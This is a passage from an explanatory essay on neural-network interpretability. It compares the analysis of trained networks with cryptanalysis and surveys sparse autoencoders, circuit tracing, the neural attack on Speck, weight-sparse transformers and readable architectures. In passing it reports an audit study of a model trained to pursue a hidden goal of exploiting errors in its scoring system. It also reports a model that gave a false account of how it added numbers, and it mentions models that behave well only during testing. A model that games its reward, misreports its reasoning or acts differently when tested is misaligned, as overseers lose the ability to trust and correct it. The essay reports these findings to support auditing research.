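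The neurons are hard to interpret one at a time. Neuron 1 goes down for both football and tax law, which are unrelated. If neuron 2 is at zero, the text may be in French, or involve none of the three concepts, or all of them. A reader who knows the three directions can decode most texts easily, but training leaves no record of those directions.

### Grown systems and white boxes

In the chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue that engineers understand the process that adjusts a network's weights but not how the weights come to produce conversation. They compare this to biologists who can read an organism's DNA but can't say how it will behave. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and is much more hopeful about AI, made a similar point in *The Urgency of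 Interpretability* (April 2025). He credited his co-founder Chris Olah with comparing the making of AI systems to growing something, and wrote that when a model summarizes a document, nobody knows precisely why it picks one word over another.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (not Reiner Pope, who compared ciphers with transformers) take the opposite view in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They call neural networks white boxes, a computer security term for systems whose internals can be inspected. A brain is a black box by this standard, because parents and teachers can influence it only through the senses. A developer can read every weight of a network, calculate how each one affects the loss, and adjust them all directly. Evolution and upbringing give most people a conscience with far cruder tools, so Belrose and Pope expect developers to do at least as well with AI.

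These claims are compatible because they answer different questions. Belrose and Pope are right that people can read and change the parts. Amodei's example is about explaining an output, and Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about what the numbers do. The disagreement is over whether reading and changing the weights is enough to control what a model does in situations its developers did not train it on. That is the question about limiting all outputs, and the white-box argument supports an optimistic answer only indirectly. A gradient shows how to improve the model on the current batch of examples, but not what the change will do on other prompts. Belrose and Pope rely on the general experience that trained behaviour carries over well. That experience is evidence, but it is statistical and weakest for the rare prompts an attacker would look for.

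People can edit a cipher without understanding it. Anyone could change the published S-boxes of DES, but outsiders didn't know why the entries had been chosen or how easily a change could weaken the cipher. Cryptographers have also tried to make programs hard to understand on purpose. In 2002 Stanley Chow and colleagues published a "white-box" version of AES, which was designed to hide a fixed key from an attacker who could read the whole program. It blended the key into large scrambled tables. Two years later Olivier Billet and colleagues extracted the key in about 2³⁰ steps. They knew that the tables had to contain AES, and used its structure to undo the scrambling.

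### What analysis after training achieves

Interpretability researchers don't know in advance what a language model's weights contain, so they have to search for structure. Barez and colleagues trace this search back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over several units. In the 2010s researchers found single neurons that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Superposition limited how much they could learn from single neurons, and by 2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping concepts.

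A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions. It takes the list *h* of neuron values at one point in the language model and approximates it as

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a direction, each *f* says how strongly that direction is present, and *n* is much larger than the number of neurons. Training minimizes the error plus a penalty on the sum of the *f*s, which keeps most of them at zero. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would recover the three pairs of values for French, football and tax law. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million such features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they turned it up, the model worked the bridge into almost every answer.

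The dictionary isn't unique, though. The neuron values for a French text about football are (0.5, 0.87), which the autoencoder can describe as one unit of French plus one of football. It could also add a single entry for "French football", which gives the same values with half the penalty. If such texts are common enough, training will favour the extra entry. Barez and colleagues list features that split or absorb one another among the method's known failures, along with duplicates, features that never respond to anything, and features that change with the random starting values. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features recurred from one random start to another.

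Finding features helps people say what the parts do. To explain a particular output, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing in March 2025 and applied it to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features that are mostly inactive on any given text.
2. They run one prompt through it, copying the attention patterns from the original model and adding a correction for the substitute's errors, so that the output comes out the same.
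3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, and keep the most important connections as a graph.
4. They test the graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

For a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. For an addition such as 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This account was wrong, so asking a model to explain its reasoning is a poor substitute for examining its internal computation.

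Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyze. In tests on a smaller model, the substitute without corrections picked the same next token as the original on half the prompts, so the features don't capture a good deal of the computation. In the fall of 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic explained in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve, which complicates methods that look for straight directions.

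Access to the internals still helps in practice. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that had scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This supports Belrose and Pope's view of the value of open internals. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and the successful ones got clues from the training data as well as the weights.

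Barez and colleagues see a growing "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They think it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that matter most for safety, such as a model that behaves well only during testing, and they warn that partial explanations can create false confidence. None of the methods described here establishes limits on a model's behaviour that hold for all prompts. A circuit graph covers one prompt, and a list of features doesn't show what the model will do with them. One response is to make networks simpler from the start, for example by forcing most of their weights to zero.

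### A network that attacked Speck

Speck, a short NSA cipher built from additions, rotations and XORs, gives a rare chance to compare what a network learned about a cipher with the cipher's complete description. At Crypto 2019, Aron Gohr presented networks that attack Speck32/64, the smallest version, which has 32-bit blocks and 22 rounds. Each network takes two ciphertexts and predicts whether their plaintexts had a certain fixed difference or were unrelated. It learns from millions of labelled pairs, and Rossi (2024) stresses in *Automatic differential cryptanalysis of symmetric ciphers* that it needs very little prior knowledge of the cipher.

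With a 32-bit block, a computer can calculate the full difference table, which gives the probability of every output difference for the chosen input difference. The table sums over all trails, so it shows how well an attacker can do using only differences. On seven rounds, the table classifies 59.1% of pairs correctly and Gohr's network 61.6%. Such a small edge matters because an attacker can guess the last round key, undo a round for many pairs, and use the network to test whether the results look like real seven-round ciphertexts. If the guess is wrong, they look random. Gohr used this method to recover keys from eleven rounds in about 2³⁸ steps, while the best earlier attack needed about 2⁴⁶.

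*SoK*, a survey of the idea's first five years by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, counts 49 peer-reviewed papers on it by May 2024. *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* (2023), by Bao, Lu and colleagues, lists a network-based attack on thirteen rounds that takes about 2⁴⁴ steps, against 2⁵⁰ for the best conventional one. But for fifteen rounds, the most that anyone had attacked, it lists only conventional attacks, and these are barely faster than trying all 2⁶⁴ keys. The paper's own attack on fourteen rounds takes about 2³⁶ steps, but it needs related keys and works for only about one key in four million. Rossi notes that Gohr's approach also did less well on other ciphers.

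### Explaining the network

The table already contains everything about the differences, so a network that beats it must use something else. Gohr tested this directly by randomizing the values of real ciphertext pairs while leaving their differences unchanged. His networks could tell the altered pairs from the originals.

Adrien Benamira and colleagues offered an explanation in 2021. They noticed that the pairs that scored highest after five rounds usually had a particular pattern of differences two rounds earlier. They also replaced the network's activation functions with ones that output only 0 or 1, so that they could write parts of the network as logical formulas, and from these they derived features that could replace its first layer. They concluded that the network builds a good approximation of the difference table, along with information about the two rounds before the last, and claimed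 that this made the network fully interpretable. They also built a conventional attack that was about as accurate as the network.

Their explanation identified where the extra information came from but, as Bao and colleagues objected, not its exact form. Bao's group found that form by examining Speck's last round, which adds two 16-bit words *x* and *y* and XORs the round key *k* into the sum *z*. The left half of the ciphertext is *z* ⊕ *k*, and the right half is *y* rotated by two bits and XORed with the left half. An attacker who XORs the two halves and reverses the rotation gets *y* without knowing the key.

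The attacker also knows how *y* and *z* differ between the two ciphertexts, because the key cancels out. The value of *y* then gives information about the carries in the addition. In one example, *z* stays the same between the two encryptions at two neighbouring bit positions, while both *x* and *y* change at the lower position and only *y* changes at the upper one.

- Each bit of *z* is the XOR of a bit of *x*, a bit of *y* and the incoming carry. At the upper position something must have cancelled the change in *y*, so the carry into it changed too.
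- That carry is the majority of the three bits added at the lower position. When *x* and *y* both change there, the majority changes only if they are equal, and then the carry is equal to *y*'s bit. The attacker now knows it.
- The carry out of the upper position is again a majority, of *x*, *y* and the known carry. Since *y* and the carry both change, the majority changes exactly if these two are equal.

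The attacker can predict whether the next carry changes by checking whether two readable bits of *y* are equal. The difference table counts both possibilities as equally likely because it averages over all values of *y*. For a particular pair, one possibility is certain, so the probability from the table either doubles or drops to zero. The attacker can't read the difference in *x*, but can often guess it. After five rounds, seven of the sixteen bits needed for the guess have their usual value more than 90% of the time. After seven rounds, the most predictable bit has its usual value only 77% of the time, so the advantage fades.

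Bao and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. On six rounds, their network classified 79.1% of pairs correctly. When they hid *y* but left the differences intact, its accuracy fell to 75.6%, about the same as the difference table. Adding their carry rules to the table generally improved it for four to seven rounds, but adding them to the network's own scores did not help, which suggests that the network already used them. A slower procedure that systematically calculates the probabilities for the known *y* was more accurate than the networks. In a version of Speck without the last key addition, where the attacker can also read *z*, a network did almost as well as the table does with one round fewer.

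This is strong evidence about which information the network uses, but these experiments did not locate the carry rule in its weights. Bao's group explained the task, showed how much an ideal attacker could gain from it, and inferred that the network gains most of this. Gerault and colleagues count nine works that try to explain such networks. One of them, by Nicoleta Bacuieti and colleagues, pruned Gohr's network and found that a version with one main block did about as well as one with ten on seven and eight rounds. The smaller version still has about 44,000 weights. In February 2024, after Bao's paper had appeared, Zheng, Zhang and Wang wrote that the specific features these networks exploit "remain unclear".

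### How much the cipher helped

Speck's structure helped at every stage of Bao's explanation. The ciphertext pair consists of four 16-bit words, each containing the last round key exactly once, so the key cancels only in XORs of an even number of words. Three of these XORs determine all the others: the difference between the left halves, the difference between the right halves, and the XOR of the two halves of one ciphertext, which gives *y*. If the round keys are independent, an attacker who sees only the pair can use nothing else. The researchers therefore had a complete list of possible clues before they looked at the network. They could also compare the network with an exact standard, the difference table, and draw on an established theory of how differences pass through addition. Finally, they could change the cipher to test their explanation, as they did when they removed the last key.

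Nobody has a complete list of the clues that predict the next word of an English sentence, or a table showing how well an ideal predictor would do. Gohr's network is also more than a million times smaller than GPT-3, so its size may have made it easier to explain as much as its subject did. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, and in 2023 they showed from its weights that it converts the numbers into angles and adds the angles with trigonometric identities. That explanation is more direct than any that anyone has given for Gohr's network, and it too relied on mathematics that was well understood before the network existed.

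Language models are harder to analyze, but some progress is possible. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million weights, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, Mary, to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the separate units that make up the model's attention layers. They first had to limit the task to sentences built from a few templates, in which the right answer is always the name that occurs only once.

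## Networks trained to be readable

Kevin Wang and colleagues searched for their circuit in a network that nobody had trained to be readable. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models to be readable by making almost every weight exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Researchers call such models weight-sparse, and ordinary models, in which almost every weight is nonzero, dense.

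Zero weights make a network easier to read because they limit its connections. In a dense model, each neuron draws on every number in its input, which makes superposition easy. If a neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept over many neurons uses up connections the network needs elsewhere, so training tends to keep each concept in a few neurons.

### Keeping only the largest weights

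Gao and colleagues add one operation to each step of ordinary training:

*θ* ← top-*k*(*θ* + Δ*θ*).

Here Δ*θ* is the usual update, and top-*k* sets every entry of a weight matrix to zero except the *k* largest in magnitude. *k* starts at the size of the whole matrix and falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. The program still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if an update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving one. The program also keeps at least four weights per neuron, even if some are small, and lets only about one in four neurons be active at once.

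The team left one part dense, a table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers that records how likely each token is to follow any other. Each entry is easy to interpret, and without the table the model would have to use its few connections to memorize common pairs.

The models were trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4. Of this, 10 billion tokens were simple, repetitive programs and 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. Most of the models had eight layers.

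### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao's team wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable, depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string. In other tasks, it has to use a file's name to decide whether a program should open the file for reading or writing, or decide whether a loop should use `range` or `enumerate`.

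For each task the team looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. A transformer's layers all take input from one running list of numbers and add their results to it, and each position in this list is a channel. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer takes input from the running list or adds to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A circuit in which a single neuron takes input from one channel and adds to another has three nodes and two edges.

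To prune the model, a program learns an on-off switch for every node by minimizing

task loss + *c* × (number of nodes left on),

where *c* sets how strongly it favours small circuits. Switching a node off means freezing it at its average value over the training text, so that it no longer carries information about the prompt. The program prunes until the loss on the task is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

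A circuit found this way is sufficient for the task, because the model still performs it with everything else frozen. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, the researchers froze only its nodes, a tiny fraction of the total, and the rest of the network did much worse on the task.

Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted the training text equally well. Making a model sparser without changing its total size gives smaller circuits but worsens its text prediction. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both prediction and readability, because the nonzero weights can be selected from a larger set. The team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

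### What it costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion low-precision operations per second in its block-multiplying units, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. A program that can't use the block units is therefore limited to about a sixteenth of their peak speed. Training also needs full-size lists of updates, even though almost all the weights are zero.

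Better software could recover some of this loss. But Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not match chips for dense models, because they would need wiring to bring each scattered weight to the right place. They conclude that sparse training is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. In an online post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao called the inefficiency "terrible" and wrote that having to train a new model is a drawback the team accepts to get clean circuits.

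### How the model closes a string

The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, so the results are weak evidence about the other tasks.

All three depend on attention. At every position in the text, an attention head calculates a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers but can be treated here as single numbers. The head's output at the last position is a weighted average of the values at all positions up to that point:

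output = Σ *aⱼvⱼ*, with *aⱼ* = exp(*q kⱼ*) / Σ exp(*q kᵢ*).

Here *q* is the query at the last position, and *kⱼ* and *vⱼ* are the key and value at position *j*. Positions whose keys fit the query well get most of the weight.

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP take input from the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
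2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last position is always about the same positive number.
3. Almost all the weight therefore goes to the opening quotation mark, and the head copies its type to the end of the text. A positive result makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative result a single one.

If the query is 1 and the key is 6 at the quotation mark and 0 at thirty other tokens, the quotation mark gets a weight of *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + 30), or 93%.

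The researchers checked their claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value for all the training text. This raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did, so the description is nearly complete, though not exact. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers think someone could have found this circuit by following the edges, without knowing the task in advance. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things.

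A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, is less tidy. One of its two heads copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type, such as `set()`. When the variable appears again, the other head uses the name to find that token and copies the type to the variable's new position. The team could explain these two steps but not every node.

### Predicting errors from a circuit

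In the bracket task, the model has to close a simple Python list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Its circuit counts opening brackets crudely. Three channels mark each opening bracket, and an early attention head averages these marks over the whole text, because its query is almost zero and exp(*q kⱼ*) is therefore about 1 everywhere. A second head then compares the average with a threshold, using a fixed term in its denominator that takes up nearly all the weight unless the average is large enough.

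A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, the threshold is 0.15 and the text is 10 tokens long. One opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the model closes one bracket. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2, which is above the threshold, so it closes two.

Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from this method and found both in the unpruned model. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list should raise the average, and it made the model close two brackets where one was right. A very long list should lower the average, since two opening brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, and it made the model close too few. The errors on long lists closely followed the strength of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

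This is the closest that research on neural networks has come to the cryptanalysis of a readable design. Jakobsen and Knudsen saw from the KN cipher's formula that its degree grew slowly, and worked out which 512 plaintexts to use in an attack. Gao's team saw that a circuit took an average where it needed a count, and worked out which programs would make the model fail, without searching through millions of prompts. The dense models make the same error, which suggests that they use the same method, but the team didn't trace their circuits to confirm it. The circuit shows where the model will fail on this task, but there may be other failures that it doesn't show.

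The bracket circuit would also have been hard to find without the task. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217 edges.

### Do the circuits describe the model?

A circuit can perform a task without performing it in the way the whole model does. Researchers call a circuit faithful if it reflects what the model really computes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI work on two-layer models trained on simple stories, using three language tasks. In two of the tasks the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found. In the third, which was about ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models did. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then found four signs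 that they could be misleading:

- Pruning could find a circuit for a meaningless task. Drori asked for "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10.
- In the real task, the full model's attention head concentrates on the name. The pruned circuit has no queries or keys, so its head averages over every token, and it works only because the remaining values are close to zero everywhere except at names.
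- Some nodes changed their meaning. One node was negative for female names in the pruned model and positive for male names in the original.
- Some circuits followed a different rule from the model. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite of the second name's gender works just as well. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero.

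All four problems arise because pruning is a kind of training. A program that can choose among thousands of nodes may assemble a solution that the full model does not use. Earlier researchers had made networks with random weights do well on image tasks just by choosing which parts to keep.

Drori's evidence doesn't apply fully to the OpenAI circuits. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their average, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. Drori also blames the pruning method, and doesn't judge whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. The best evidence for the OpenAI bracket circuit is that it correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model, which a circuit with the wrong rule would be unlikely to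 do.

The normalization step before a model's output makes pruning look better than it is, because it scales up the few numbers that remain after pruning. When Drori kept the full model's scaling factors, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This change made circuits follow the model's rule more often in one sparse model but less often in another.

A commenter on Drori's post suggested a stricter test. The researcher chooses the nodes to keep, and a program then searches for the set of other nodes that raises the loss most when switched off. A circuit passes only if it works whichever of the other nodes are switched off. Cryptographers similarly require a cipher to stay secure when the attacker chooses the plaintexts.

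### Explaining single weights

In July 2026 Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning altogether. They asked when each weight matters, over the whole range of text the model deals with. For a sample of nonzero weights in the MLPs, they repeated the following steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each token.
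2. Give a language model the passages that account for 90% of the change, and ask it for short Python functions that pick out such passages. One function might return true when the current token is `import` or `from`.
3. Test each function *f* by switching the weight on only where *f* is true.

If *L*₀ is the loss of the intact model, *L*₋ the loss without the weight and *L_f* the loss with the weight on only where *f* is true, then the function recovers

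*R*(*f*) = (*L*₋ − *L_f*) / (*L*₋ − *L*₀)

of the weight's effect. A function that is true almost everywhere would recover nearly all of it and explain nothing. The researchers therefore also calculate *R* for the opposite function, which is true where *f* is false. A weight passes if the best function recovers at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and the function is true for no more than half of the tokens.

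They tried the method on OpenAI's sparse model, on a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and on Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The last column of the table counts only weights whose functions kept working reliably on ten more samples of text.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new text | Weights that pass reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
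| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column. The percentages also vary by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models stays the same. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects pass reliably. The researchers correctly add that most of a sparse model's weights count as explained because zero weights need no explanation, but those zero weights contribute nothing to the model's computation.

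Some of the results show more than a neuron's label would. In OpenAI's model, one neuron responds to numbers, and its nine input weights respond to different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. But the functions only describe when a weight matters, not what it does. Most look at two or three neighbouring tokens at most, and none tracks a condition such as being inside an open string, although the circuit for closing strings depends on such a condition. So a reader with a function for every weight would still have to work out how the weights combine.

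Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's sparse model as a sparse core with a dense output head, the part that turns the last layer's numbers into scores for each token. They say this design loses less ability than a fully sparse model. Drori's own description mentions no dense head. It lists two-layer models with 1 in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero, alongside a dense one. The number of nonzero weights ranges from 0.5 to 1.4 million across the models, so they are a poor basis for judging how much ability a dense head would save.

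### Bridges to dense models

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with small bridges between the two models. Before every attention step and every MLP, one part of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part converts the sparse model's activations back.

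The training has three aims besides predicting text. The first is that the translations should be accurate in both directions. The second is that the final prediction should match the dense model's when the computation starts in the dense model and crosses to the sparse one, and the third is that it should also match when the computation crosses the other way. Ideally, any mixture of sparse and dense steps would work, but a four-layer model has eight steps and so 256 possible mixtures, and the team trained only on those with a single crossing.

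Researchers tested the bridge between a sparse model and a dense one by changing one number in the sparse model and carrying the change across to the dense model. In a prompt with a double-quoted string, they set the channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. Another channel in the sparse model encoded whether a line started with a word such as `if` or `while`, which requires a colon at the end of the line. Changing that channel made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker.

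The two tests show that a number with a clear meaning in the sparse model corresponds to something with a similar meaning in the dense one, but not that the dense model calculates it in the same way. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, and the team calls the results preliminary. It suggests training bridged models only on text that matters for safety, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than covering everything. It also proposes building a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger models.

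A code repository called *Sparse Weight Decomposition* contains another method for analyzing existing models. The method rewrites a dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones and treats the numbers passed from one to the other as the parts of a circuit. The repository has settings for all 48 main matrices in GPT-2 small, and for one matrix in each of the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The method doesn't require a second language model, but it relies on the two sparse matrices reproducing the original well enough.

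### Other readable designs

Other researchers have limited different parts of a network in order to make it readable.

| Design | What it limits | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Number of connections | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Top-*k* neurons | Number of active neurons | Wider layers | 5 layers, children's stories |
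| Softmax linear units | Small activations | Little or none | Dozens of layers |
| Bilinear layers | Form of the nonlinear step | Little or none | Image classifiers and small language models |
| Transformer programs | What each attention head can use | Not known for large models | A few layers |
| Concept bottlenecks | Path from the network to its output | Some ability, by one developer's account | 8 billion weights |

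Softmax linear units come from Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced them in 2022. They multiply each neuron's value by its share of a softmax, the same calculation that sets the weights in attention:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*).

Neuron values of 4, 1, 1 and 1 become about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The strongest neuron suppresses the others, which encourages neurons to specialize. In blind tests, the share of neurons whose meaning people could easily state rose from 35% to 60%, and the models performed about as well as before. But Barez and colleagues point out that the suppressed neurons still carry many unrelated concepts at low strength, and that a later normalization step can amplify them again. Drori's pruned circuits benefited from the same kind of rescaling.

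Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a 5-layer model with 8,192 neurons per layer. At each position, the model sets all but the 8 strongest neurons in each layer to exactly zero. To measure readability, they had a language model describe 100 neurons from the passages that activate them most, then use each description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new passages. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

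The cost was modest. The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and found that the loss roughly follows

*L* = 1.70 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015),

where *M* is the width of the layer relative to a basic size and *K* is the number of active neurons. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore takes a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss. The formula comes from children's stories and tiny models, so it may not hold for larger ones.

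Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits for single prompts. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons gave "eat" at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. The median over 15 further prompts was 12 neurons. These circuits are as small as OpenAI's, but each explains one prediction, while each of OpenAI's explains a whole task. Drori's objections apply here too, because the researchers found the circuits by setting all the other neurons to zero.

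The model's more original use is to test tools that people apply to dense networks. Since the researchers know exactly which neurons produced each MLP output, they can check whether a tool recovers them. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer's output found directions with an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, the kind of substitute MLP that Anthropic uses for circuit tracing, reached 0.71. Neither tool found the true directions exactly, even when set to look for the correct number of neurons.

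Bilinear layers have a readable formula instead of readable neurons. They replace the activation function with a product of two linear functions:

*h* = (*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each output is then a sum of terms *bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*. It has degree 2 in the inputs, like the cube in the KN cipher, and standard matrix algebra can rewrite it as a weighted sum of squares,

Σ *λᵣ*(*uᵣ* · *x*)²,

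in which each *u* is a pattern that the layer compares with its input. If a few *λ*s are much larger than the rest, a person needs to look at only a few patterns. Michael Pearce and colleagues used this in 2024 to find small circuits and to construct inputs that fool an image classifier, working from the weights alone. In tests by Noam Shazeer in 2020, transformers with bilinear layers predicted text slightly better than those with ReLU layers of the same size. But the formula covers one layer. Attention and normalization come between the layers of a language model, and neither has such a simple form.

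Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a separate learned curve on every connection, which people can plot and sometimes recognize as a familiar function. Barez and colleagues note that these networks take more computation to train than ordinary MLPs, and that nobody has yet shown convincingly that they work at the scale of large language models. Florent Draye and colleagues trained existing models further so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens. The models performed almost as well as before, which suggests that much of their earlier attention was unnecessary.

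In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen introduced transformer programs, which are networks constrained so strongly that a script can convert their trained weights into a Python program. Each attention head may use only a few named variables and must match them by a fixed rule. On problems such as sorting short lists and finding names in text, these networks did about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. Tracr, a compiler from David Lindner and colleagues, instead turns a human-written program into a transformer's weights. Its networks are readable because people already know the algorithm, so Tracr does not help with tasks that nobody can program.

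The largest networks designed to be readable are still mostly opaque. In a concept-bottleneck language model, the prediction passes through a layer in which each neuron stands for a concept that people chose, such as positive sentiment. Chung-En Sun and colleagues built one from Meta's Llama 3 8B in 2024. A few concepts can't carry everything needed to write a sentence, so they also let the prediction use other neurons, which they trained not to duplicate the concepts. In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight model trained with a similar design from the start. It combines tens of thousands of concepts that the developers supplied, a larger number that it learned itself, and a remainder that belongs to neither. The company's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, said that it had about 90% of the ability of existing models. Users can see which concepts contributed to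 a word and turn them up or down, but they can't see how the billions of weights before the bottleneck produced those concepts. Gao's team could follow that kind of computation edge by edge in a much smaller model.

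## Networks built so that a property can be proved

People can sometimes understand part of a network without being able to prove much about the whole. Gao's team could trace how a sparse model closes a string, but had no theorem about its behaviour on every program. Conversely, a RevNet can run backwards whatever its layers have learned, so its users can rely on that property without understanding any of its weights.

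The limit on AES trails is similar, because it holds for every key. AES has a fixed structure and a variable key, much as a language model has a fixed architecture and weights set by training. This comparison is only a way to sort a network's properties, not an established idea in research on verifying networks. It suggests asking first which properties hold for every setting of the weights.

### Properties that hold for any weights

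A standard language model can't use tokens that come later in the text. In each attention head, the output at one position is a weighted average over that position and the earlier ones, because the program gives every later position a share of zero. The MLPs process each position separately. The numbers at each position start out depending only on the token there, so no layer can bring in information from later tokens, whatever the model's weights are. This doesn't rule out planning. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it.

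Designers can also make a network monotone, which means that raising an input never lowers the output. A bank might want this so that a higher income never lowers a credit score. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, every layer preserves order, and so does the whole network. To keep the weights from being negative, a designer can train a number *v* for each weight and use *v*² as the weight.

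The guarantee limits what the network can learn. With ReLU, such a network can represent only functions that curve upwards, so it could not learn a score that levels off at high incomes. In the late 1990s Joseph Sill avoided this problem with a design that takes minimums and maximums over groups of linear functions.

A property that holds for every setting of the weights also holds for the random weights before training and for weights that someone has trained to do harm. If a developer could train an architecture to help people break into computers, no property of the architecture alone can rule out that behavior. AES doesn't have this difficulty because its users want the same properties from every key. Most of what people want from a language model depends on the particular weights found in training.

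### Limiting how far the output can move

Designers can also restrict the weights during training, so that a property holds for every setting the restriction allows. Small changes to a picture can flip a classifier's answer, so many researchers have tried to limit how far a change in the input can move the output. A function *f* has a Lipschitz bound of *K* if

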